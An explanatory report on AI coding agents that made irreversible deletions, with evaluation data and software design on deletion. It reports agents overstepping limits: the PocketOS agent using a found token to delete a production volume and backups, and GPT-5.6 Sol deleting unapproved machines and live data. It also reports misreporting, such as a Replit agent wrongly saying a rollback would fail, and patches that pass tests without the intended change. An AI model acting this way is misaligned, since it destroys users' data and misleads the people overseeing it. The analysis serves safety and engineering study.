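Terraform keeps a record of what it manages and uses that record to decide what to create or remove. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to clean up duplicates but removed the production system instead. Nolan traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what it could safely delete. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* reports that the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted the network, servers and database, along with the database's automatic snapshots. AWS later restored a snapshot, recovering two and a half years of data.

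Terraform can produce a plan that lists every change before it makes any. In a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026), Grigorev admits that he let Claude Code both produce the plan and carry it out. One commenter replied that the whole point of having two steps is for someone to check the plan before applying it.

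This incident is weak evidence of poor judgement by the model. A person working from the same faulty record could have deleted the same things, and Claude's advice about sharing infrastructure was better than Grigorev's decision. The incident is stronger evidence of the danger of letting one agent both make a plan and carry it out. Grigorev concluded that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

### PocketOS, April 2026

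On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent's login details didn't match the ones the system expected. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

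Deleting a volume and starting again can be a sensible fix for such a problem in staging, where the data is replaceable, but this volume held the production database. The agent looked for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. A single request removed the volume and the backups stored with it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

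Railway carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no delay when a program sent the same request directly. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that these deletions were immediate and permanent and quoted documentation that warned of this. Railway's chief executive still told Crane that the loss of his volume "1000% shouldn't be possible".

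Accounts of what followed disagree, including on how long the disruption lasted. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, as does OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident register entry whose text is labelled as AI-generated. Crane's post instead says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. He doesn't say how long the service was completely down.

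Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane's post supports this date. He wrote on a Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday", and he mentions a Railway announcement of 23 April as coming the day before the incident. One copy of the post is dated 26 April, which would wrongly put the deletion on 25 April.

Computing reports that Railway recovered the data after two days, and Railway confirmed the recovery to Live Science. However, Crane's post describes three months of reservations as gone, and the OECD entry still lists significant data loss. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. While the data was missing, people arrived on the Saturday to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane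 spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The PocketOS case is the best evidence among the five that a capable model chose badly. Railway and its customer had opposing interests, yet they agree that nobody asked for a deletion and that the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine. Their accounts aren't fully independent, since Railway could see the request it received but probably relied on Crane for what happened before that.

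### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship model in July 2026. Within days, the investor Matt Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing his production database. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) relays an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said the deletions were more likely when users gave the model full access to the computer and turned off both the sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to a limited area, and an automatic review that rejects risky actions.

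A setting called HOME holds the location of a user's personal folder. Sottiaux said the model tried to change HOME to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Displaying the location before deleting the folder would have revealed the error.

This explanation fits Shumer's case, where the model had been asked to clean up files, but it doesn't obviously explain what happened to Lemos. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) writes that Sol decided on its own to run "destructive integration tests" in Lemos's case. Such tests create and erase data to check whether the parts of a program work together. They are harmless on a test database, but running them on a live one can erase real data.

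Vaughan adds that every reported deletion happened with full access and no sandbox. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so this is expected, but nobody has published how many people use each setting, so we can't tell how much safer the sandboxed users were. The Sol cases show that a leading model still made this kind of mistake a year after the Replit incident. The same month, Antipov reported a case in which a Claude Opus 5 agent confused staging with production, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one developer.

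### Acting on an unchecked belief

In most of these cases, the agent took an action it couldn't undo based on an unverified belief about what something was. The table omits the Replit case because the agent's belief is unknown, and the entry for Lemos is an inference from the tests that Sol ran.

| Case | What the agent took to be true | A check that would have shown otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The new folder exists | Listing the folder |
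| Grigorev | The resources are duplicates | Reading Terraform's list of what it will remove |
| PocketOS | The volume belongs only to staging | Looking up which environments use it |
| Sol, Shumer's files | HOME points to a temporary folder | Displaying the location |
| Sol, Lemos's database | The database is safe to test on | Checking which database the program is connected to |

OpenAI's staff ran into the same problem, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking, then stopped their running processes and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. Failing to find the named machines gave Sol no reason to believe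 that the user's approval covered others.

A simple calculation shows how much certainty an irreversible action requires. Suppose a belief has a probability q of being wrong, acting on it when it is wrong costs L, and a reliable check costs c. The check is worth making whenever

qL > c.

If checking takes two minutes and a mistaken deletion would waste 100 hours of work, or 6,000 minutes, the check saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 2/6,000, or one in 3,000. An agent would need to be more than 99.97% sure to skip it. If someone could undo the deletion in ten minutes, the threshold would be 2/10, and being 80% sure would be enough. An agent that acts on good guesses can therefore be efficient in a test folder but reckless if it does the same in a live system.

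### What an agent's "confession" can show

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. Most of the coverage included the agent's reply, which listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls the reply "the agent on the record, in writing". Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can produce text likely to appease a user.

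Parts of the reply are still useful because someone could check a log to see whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had requested a deletion. The agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is harder to check, because it could have looked back over its commands and made up a plausible motive. Text the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane doesn't quote any.

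The Replit case gives a more practical reason for doubt. The agent that wrote that it had panicked also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Anyone who believed this might have given up on data that was still recoverable. After a deletion, the hosting company and the backups are more reliable sources than the agent.

The reasoning a model writes before acting may also help to prevent a loss. In OpenAI's tests, Sol described planned deletions in its reasoning more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, so a second model that read only this reasoning could spot destructive behaviour more easily. OpenAI notes that this improvement does not necessarily mean the behaviour is more common.

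### The model's choice or the people's setup

Crane blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. His main complaint is that an agent can ignore written rules, whereas permissions and confirmation steps can stop it. Railway accepts part of this and has changed its system, but Abdelwahab stresses that the agent decided on its own that deletion was a reasonable step. Computing reports that others blame PocketOS for giving critical work to an AI agent.

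The case for blaming the model is strongest where it acted outside its task, as it did at PocketOS. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in its own models, which tend to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. Few people would write a rule against deleting a customer database to fix a staging login, because they wouldn't expect a colleague to need one.

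But people make these mistakes too. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a production volume, and did not mention an agent. A system that lets one mistaken request destroy a business's records is dangerous whoever sends the request. Many commenters on Slashdot took this view of the Sol deletions and blamed the users for switching off protections. Others replied that ordinary programs have always had access to a user's personal folder, so a user might reasonably expect an AI tool to have the same access without wiping the folder.

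Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation for a failure over another. A December outage at Amazon Web Services followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding tool make, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites. Amazon calls the outage "user error". Both accounts can be true, since an engineer can be wrong to trust a tool that then makes a mistake.

The two explanations are useful for different purposes. Someone comparing models needs to know whether the model had a better option, and at PocketOS it did. Changing permissions and backups is more useful for preventing the next loss, because those protect against mistakes by any model or person. Crane was already using a leading model with explicit safety rules, so buying a better model would not have been a dependable fix.

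### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

Developers can test for this behaviour before accidents happen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits that a user had made while the models were working. Even a simple request like "clean the folder" could lead to commands that permanently erase files.

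OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to avoid this by having a simulated user make conflicting edits during practice tasks and rewarding the model if it did not undo them. OpenAI then built a test of whether models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. A score of 1 would mean that a model always did both.

| Model | Date of system card | Avoided destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | February 2026 | 0.66 |
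| GPT-5.1-Codex | February 2026 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | February 2026 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, retested | July 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 |

The February figures come from OwnYourAI's copy of OpenAI's table, and the last two values in that copy match those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The April figure comes from a summary by bayesiansapien (2026). Terra and Luna are smaller, cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

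Scores improved until GPT-5.5 and then fell. In the July figures, Sol failed to avoid destructive actions in 17% of cases, about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, which failed in 12%. OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly lower and points out that both models score 0.44 on a combined measure, which requires a model to complete the task correctly and leave the user's data alone. But that measure counts an unfinished task and a lost file equally as failures, so a model can match its predecessor's score while doing more damage. The decline may be partly because OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be cautious but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them.

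In a harder test, a model must undo its own work after a long task without disturbing the user's work. "Perfect reversion" means that the model removed only its own changes.

| Model | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test, which resembled its training, but worse on this one. Training it to leave a user's edits alone during a task evidently didn't make it protect them while cleaning up afterwards. Perfect reversion rose sharply from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but mostly because GPT-5.5 removed its own changes more completely. The share of cases in which the user's work survived rose only from 53% to 57%.

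OpenAI replayed the beginnings of internal coding sessions and had GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them, in an attempt to test the models on something closer to real work. Another model graded the results. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says such actions were still rare in absolute terms and suspects that Sol's greater persistence was partly responsible. The card came out on 9 July, so OpenAI had measured this tendency before the reports from Shumer and Lemos spread.

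These scores are most useful for comparing models on the same test. They don't measure how often an agent will delete a production database, because the avoidance and reversion tests are designed to create conflicts over files, and the replayed sessions come from OpenAI's own staff, who often use the highest reasoning settings.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Public reports don't show how often models make destructive mistakes, because they don't give the total number of mistakes or the number of jobs in which one could have happened. People are more likely to post about a wiped database than about a job that went normally, and a company that has lost customer data may not disclose it. Sottiaux told users that Sol's mistaken deletions happen "extremely rarely" but gave no figure.

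Several reports in one week don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because even a very low rate could produce frequent reports. As a made-up example, if people ran a million jobs a day and one in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion, there would be about ten such deletions every day.

A low rate per job can also add up for a single user. If each job independently has a probability p of causing a serious deletion, the probability of at least one in n jobs is

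1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each job had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious deletion, a company that ran 5,000 jobs a year would have a 39% chance of at least one in a given year. Precautions can therefore be worthwhile even when almost every job goes well.

### Protections against irreversible deletion

The most direct protection is to keep an agent away from data it has no reason to change. According to OpenAI, Codex by default runs commands on a user's computer in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits file edits to the current project. This should stop an agent from deleting a personal folder outside the project or reaching a database over the internet. Users can approve commands outside the sandbox when a task needs more access, so the protection depends on them not approving commands out of habit.

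Separate credentials for staging and production would have helped at PocketOS, because a token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all had full power. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. However, a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the volume, because limiting where a token works doesn't limit what it can do there. Crane wants limits on both.

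Backups need to be stored where a request that deletes the original data can't reach them. PocketOS's ordinary backups became unavailable along with the volume, and Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with his database. In both cases, the hosting company recovered the data from copies that the agent had not destroyed, but customers can't always count on this. When a user deleted data inside a Railway database without having enabled backups, someone replied that there was nothing Railway could do. The user, docrocket-mad, objected in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that Railway had just described keeping disaster backups for everyone. A safer option is point-in-time recovery, which Railway offers as a setting. It continuously saves a database's changes to separate storage, so the owner can restore the database to any moment in the saved period. Owners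 should also practise a restore, because PocketOS found out only after the deletion that its latest usable backup was three months old.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway now waits 48 hours before deleting data for good, whether the request comes from a program or through its website. This is a soft delete, which marks data as deleted but keeps it, unlike a hard delete. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway made the change in response to the PocketOS incident. The delay covers deleting a volume but not wiping it, as a reply in muckenhammer-create's help thread explained.

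A confirmation step is useful only if the agent can't complete it. Crane suggests typing the volume's name, but an agent could do that as easily as a person. He also suggests approval by text message or email, which is stronger if the agent can't access the phone or mailbox. Models usually ask for confirmation when a developer's policy requires it. In OpenAI's tests of models operating a computer, Sol scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 in a general category. These scores are good, but too low for a company to rely on the model asking for confirmation as the only protection for its records.

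A preview lets someone compare what the agent intends to remove with what it will remove. Terraform offers one, and Railway can hold changes for review before applying them. The preview should show the environment and whether the data is live, since a list of identifiers could look the same for staging and production. Someone other than the agent also has to see the preview before the deletion runs. Grigorev let the agent both prepare the plan and carry it out, and he now has safeguards like these in mind when he warns other users.

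## Designing software and data systems

If an agent writes a program that handles deletion badly, the harm can continue long after the agent has finished. Month after month, as customers use the program, it keeps some records it should erase and erases others it should keep. Each part can work as intended, because the mistake is in how the parts fit together.

### What deleting a record can mean

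A database stores each record, such as a customer or an order, as a row in a table. A hard delete removes the row, which can then be recovered only from a backup, according to *Two timestamps, three actions*, a lesson for web developers. A soft delete usually relies on an extra column in each table called deleted_at, as Brandur describes in *Soft deletion*. The program writes the current time there instead of removing the row. Clearing that value is supposed to restore the record.

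Soft deletion works only if the rest of the program ignores rows marked as deleted. Ruby Weekly's *The Day Soft Deletes Caused Chaos* describes a programmer who removed a line that loaded a library, forgetting that the library also hid soft-deleted records. A background job then picked up old claims on concert seats and released seats that people had paid for, so the same seat at a Shawn Mendes concert sold several times.

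Rows also refer to each other. An order contains the ID of the customer who placed it, and a database can require that this customer exists. With that rule in place, if someone hard-deletes a customer who has orders, the database either blocks the deletion or deletes the orders too, which is called a cascading deletion. Soft deletes can also cascade. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes research software that marks a project, its candidate papers and its usage logs as deleted in one transaction, so the database makes either all of these changes or none.

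A retention period is how long an organisation keeps a kind of data before erasing it. Without one, soft-deleted rows pile up forever. *Soft Delete vs Hard Delete* suggests automatically erasing them after a set time, such as 90 days, and warns that soft deletion retains data rather than deleting it. Even after the program erases a row, copies remain in earlier backups until those backups expire.

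### A "delete my account" button with inconsistent rules

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to add a "delete my account" button. The agent's code marks the customer's database row as deleted without removing it, but permanently removes her orders. It doesn't touch her uploaded files or the search index, a separate copy of the data arranged for fast searching.

This example is invented, as there seems to be no published case of a model writing these rules. The nearest evidence is *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (2026), a study of data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect and keep only the personal data it needs. The study found that Android apps written by language models reproduced risky practices common in existing apps. Its guidelines for developers include clearing stored credentials and sessions when a user deletes an account.

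A developer could defend each of the shop's rules separately. Hiding the customer's row lets her change her mind, and erasing her orders looks thorough. Each piece of code also passes a reasonable test of its own.

| Data | What the button does | Test that the code passes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's row | Hides it | She can no longer log in | Her name and address stay in the database indefinitely |
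| Orders | Erases them | No orders remain under her ID | The sales records no longer match the bank statement |
| Uploaded files | Nothing | A customer can upload a file and open it | Old links to her files still work |
| Search index | Nothing | Searching for a name finds the right customer | Staff searches still show her details |

Suppose a shop took £10,000 in March, including £260 from one customer, and reported the total to the tax authority. If she deletes her account in April and her orders are deleted with it, the March orders in the database add up to £9,740, which is £260 less than the shop reported. If a lamp she bought breaks in May, the shop has no record of the sale to check before refunding her.

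The shop has the opposite problem with privacy, because it has kept too much personal data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) describes how the French regulator fined the online retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating people's accounts while keeping their data. The Swedish regulator reprimanded Rebtel Networks, which had agreed to delete a customer's email address but kept sending marketing to it.

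Recovery is also difficult. If the customer changes her mind the next day, the shop can restore her profile, but her order history will be empty because her orders now exist only in a backup. Restoring the whole backup would erase the orders other customers have placed since, so someone has to extract her rows by hand.

More tests of the same kind would not catch these problems. A useful test would create a customer with an order, a file and an entry in the search index, press the button, and then check what is left in all four places. Whoever writes that test must first decide what should be left in each.

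### A consistent policy for the same shop

To make that decision, a designer has to know why the business keeps each kind of data, what the law requires, who may need the data back and where the copies are. The answers differ, so a consistent policy doesn't treat every table alike. Hall's *The hard truth about soft deletion* describes a team that found a deleted_at column on most tables of an old application and asked what the column was for before copying it into the new one.

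The law can require a business to keep data as well as to erase it. Article 17 makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to handle legal claims. Danish betting law, for example, requires companies to keep betting records for five years. Bet365 therefore had a good reason to refuse a customer's deletion request, but the regulator faulted it for not telling the customer why. The shop should tell its customers what it keeps and why.

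When deleting a record, it is easy to overlook copies of it. Sun and colleagues found that delete commands in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, only mark records at first and remove them at an unpredictable later time. Elasticsearch also has no command for removing a single record from a snapshot, which serves as a backup, so the researchers had to restore the snapshot, delete the record and make a new snapshot.

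The following policy would suit the shop. The periods of 30 and 35 days are only examples.

| Data | Why the shop keeps it | When the customer presses the button | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and login | She may change her mind | Hide it | Erase it after 30 days |
| Orders and invoices | Tax, accounts and refunds | Keep them, but let only accounts staff see them | Erase them when the legal period ends |
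| Uploaded files | She may change her mind | Block access | Erase them after 30 days |
| Search index | Faster searches | Remove her entries | Rebuild them if she returns |
| Backups | Recovery from accidents | Leave them alone | Let each one expire after 35 days |

Orders refer to the customer by a random ID, so the shop can erase her profile without breaking the orders. The invoices contain only the personal details the law requires. The last backup containing her profile could date from day 30, so every copy of the profile will be gone within 30 + 35 = 65 days. The shop also keeps a list of the IDs whose profiles it has erased, so that it can erase them again if it restores a backup.

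Article 17 doesn't specify a number of days, so the shop would need legal advice on whether 65 days is acceptable. Sun and colleagues conclude from regulators' decisions that an organisation must respond within a month but may take longer to erase the data. Google promises to erase all copies from its cloud service within 180 days. A customer who says she wants her data erased doesn't need the 30-day wait, so the shop could skip it for her.

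Brandur's alternative, which Willison summarises in *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, is also a good design. It moves deleted records into a separate table, where staff can recover them by hand until they expire. The rest of the program then can't pick them up by accident, as the ticket seller's did. With either design, a single database transaction can't cover the uploaded files or the search engine, because they are separate systems. The program has to send the deletion to each of them and retry if one fails. *Soft deletes and data retention* recommends also sending other systems a deletion message at final erasure, so that they remove their copies too.

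People get this wrong as well. Sun and colleagues found that regulators cited Article 17 in 205 decisions during the GDPR's first five years. At most 23 concerned the kinds of fault in this example: deletions that didn't reach every copy, missing or faulty deletion functions, and database designs that got in the way. Many more were about requests that organisations ignored, answered late or wrongly refused. The researchers point out that a customer notices an unanswered request more easily than a forgotten copy, so the true share of technical faults may be higher.

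### Rules missing from the database

An agent asked to write a deletion button may never see the shop's policy. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, tested what models do when a database has rules that its design doesn't state. They used a small university database with six such rules, including that a student and an instructor must not share an email address, even though they are in separate tables, and that an instructor can advise at most five students. For each rule, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each wrote the command for one specific change five times, for a total of 60 trials.

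None of the 60 commands included any check. This result overstates the models' poor judgement, because nobody could guess a limit of five students from the design of a database. But a competent engineer would expect each person to have a different ID, and the models didn't check for that either.

The researchers then ran another 60 trials with all six rules written in the prompt.

| Response when the prompt stated the rules | Trials |
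|---|---|
| Skips a forbidden change without reporting an error | 40 |
| Checks the rule and reports an error | 15 |
| No check | 4 |
| Empty response | 1 |

Most of these commands would keep a bad record out, at least when only one program is running. The most common type does so silently, so a user could believe that the database had saved a change when it hadn't. Bad records can still get in when two programs make changes at the same time. Suppose an instructor with a limit of five students has four, and two programs each try to add one. Both count four before either adds a student, so the instructor ends up with six. Only one of the 60 responses used the general protection that the database offers against this. Others locked tables so that nothing else could write to them, and one locked seven of the eight tables to add a single row.

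Kalumin and Deshpande read the commands but did not run them against each other, and larger models may do better. They are also developing a way to enforce such rules inside the database, which gives them a stake in the result. Their remedy is still sensible, because a rule in the database applies to every program that writes to it, while a rule in a prompt depends on the model implementing it correctly each time.

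### MenuGen and the two email addresses

Models can also choose a bad design even when they have all the information they need. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, Karpathy describes building an app that generates pictures of the dishes on a menu. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, wrote all the code through the code editor Cursor. Users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through Stripe, a payment company. Claude's code decided whose account to credit by comparing the email address from the payment with those of the Google accounts, although a user's two addresses can differ.

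Matching a payment to an account by email works only when the customer uses the same address for both. Suppose Maya signs in with Google as maya@home.example, but types maya@work.example at the checkout because she wants the receipt at work. Stripe takes her money and reports a payment from the work address. The app looks for an account with that address, finds none and adds no credits. If she had typed a shared work address that a colleague had used to sign up, the colleague would have received her credits.

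The fix is to give each account an ID that never changes and attach it to the payment. If Maya's account is number 7312, the app sends 7312 to Stripe with her payment request, and Stripe returns it with the confirmation, so her email address doesn't matter. Claude rewrote the code this way as soon as Karpathy pointed out the problem, so it evidently knew how. The original version worked when a user had the same email address for both services, so a developer who tested it that way would have missed the problem.

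Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, writes that the matching worked until two addresses diverged, which suggests that it failed on a real payment. In his own post, Karpathy describes catching the flaw before the payment system went live and mentions no customer who lost credits. His account is also a single anecdote about a model that several newer ones have replaced, so it shows what such a mistake looks like but not how common it is now.

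Human designers have made similar choices for decades. Sun and colleagues list six long-standing practices that make deletion difficult, one of which is using personal data to identify records. The French retailer Carrefour could not delete customers' email addresses because its database used them to link records, and a Danish taxi company had the same problem with phone numbers. Regulators rejected this excuse and ordered the companies to redesign their systems. If the shop in the earlier example had identified its customers by email address, it would have had to rebuild the links between profiles and orders to erase a profile and keep the orders.

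### Code that a fix should remove

Models also tend to avoid deleting code, even though agents have deleted live databases that should have been kept. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model tries to solve each problem by writing a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and automated tests check whether the patch works. The set also includes a human developer's patch for each problem.

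The researchers compared the two for five models whose results dated from July to November 2025. If G is the set of lines the developer deleted and M the set the model deleted, the model's deletion recall is

|G ∩ M| / |G|,

the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. So even patches that passed the tests left about three in ten of the developer's deletions undone on an average task.

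The models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the deletions and the correct function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but they removed the exact line for only 45% to 52%. This last figure is lower than their recall because it gives equal weight to each line rather than each task. A model that deletes the only line in one task and three of nine in another has an average recall of 67%, but has deleted only 40% of the lines. The lower figure therefore suggests that the models did worst on tasks with many lines to remove.

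The models often wrapped code in a condition instead of deleting it. In one task, the developer removed an obsolete statement, while a model kept it and added a condition so that it ran only in some cases. Both versions passed the tests. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this pattern "Guard-and-Go" and found it in 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%). Another language model classified the patches, though it had to quote the lines that supported each label. In the most common form, the new condition handles the reported problem and the old code still runs for everything else. Anyone who later changes the program has to work out whether it needs both paths.

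Keeping the old code can be reasonable, since a problem can have more than one good solution. To see how much the tests missed, the researchers took 34 tasks and added a check that fails if a particular piece of code remains. They then ran four newer models on these tasks.

| Model | Passed the original tests | Also removed the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 34 | 14 of 34 |
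| GLM-5.2 | 26 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18 of 34 | 10 of 34 |
| Total | 86 of 136 (63.2%) | 57 of 136 (41.9%) |

The 21-point drop is larger than it would be on typical tasks, because the researchers started with tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch, then left out those where an existing test already covered the deletion. The added check also looks only for the text of the old code, so it would fail a good solution that kept that code. The result shows that tests can miss unwanted code in patches by recent models, but it doesn't show that a third of their passing patches are bad.

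### When deletion is the whole task

In ordinary repairs, a model might leave code in place because nobody asked for its removal. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks in which the model gets a whole file and is asked only to remove something from it. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 got the most edits right (79.0%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol (74.0%). Qwen3-30B got the fewest right (18.0%). The tasks are the 200 most complex edits from more than 74,000 candidates, so models should do better on everyday requests.

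Most failures left some of the unwanted code behind, but stronger models did not make fewer mistakes of every kind. GPT-4.1 left unwanted code in 114 of the 200 tasks, and in another 14 it removed all of that code but also made some other wrong change. For Sol, the numbers were 20 and 32, so it finished deletions much more often but also went too far more often. Sol made a similar mistake on a larger scale at OpenAI when it cleaned up the wrong virtual machines.

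Telling models explicitly to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped all five models in this part of the study, though a person who can list those lines has already done most of the work. With the lines listed, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 97.7% of the 173 tasks for which it had usable results. Sol still failed 19.5% of the time, mostly because it deleted more than the listed lines or added something.

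A small experiment suggests that training can reduce the problem. Researchers added examples of deletion to the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters, and these examples made up about 0.7% of the total. The model's success on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, and its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.4% to 30.7%. But it also became more likely to delete more than it should. The gains may not carry over to leading models, because the experiment used one small model that started from a very low score.

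### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, review proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) before merging them into the project's official code (main), and they can object to problems that no test covers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much difference this review makes. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 model-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. Going by the counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, which they rarely were.

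The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the newest released in 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how strict or inconsistent such decisions can be. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

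Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR also found signs that models were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. With only the leading model at each point in time included, the difference was 4.1 points a year and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

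The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked, but their code quality was poor because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. These last failures are closest to poor judgement, because a newcomer can learn a project's conventions by reading the surrounding code. The other failures are often plain errors that better tests could have caught. Code quality accounted for most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5 did considerably worse on it than the Anthropic models.

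The models had a single attempt, which put them at a disadvantage because a human developer normally revises a patch after comments from the maintainers. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers ignored missing tests that they would normally require, which helped the models. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human patches. No model from 2026 took part, so the 24-point figure may not describe current models. The results from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 on the 34 deletion tasks show only that a patch can still pass the tests without making the change a developer would have made.

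### Code quality over the longer run

A patch that a maintainer accepts can still make a program harder to change a year later. There is less evidence on this, and much of it is indirect. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a 2026 report by GitClear, a company that analyses code, which covers 623 million code changes. Edits that removed or updated code more than a year old fell by 74% after 2023, while constructs that hide errors became 47% more common. Both trends are consistent with models adding code around old code instead of removing it. But the figures cover software development as a whole, during years when much else changed, and don't separate code written by models from code written by people.

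Another study they cite found that projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, rejected 46.4% of the fixes agents had written. That rate needs a human baseline, because METR's maintainers also rejected about a third of the patches written by people. Reviewers of agents' code also routinely delete whole unnecessary functions, and test scores don't include the time they spend reading them first.

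Karpathy has made the same complaint since MenuGen. Dubach quotes him describing agents' code as working but "very bloaty", with a lot of copying and pasting and awkward, brittle abstractions. Copied code causes much the same problem as inconsistent deletion rules. If a program contains four copies of the code that hides a customer's profile, a developer who changes the policy has to find all four, and each copy's test will still pass even if the copies behave differently.

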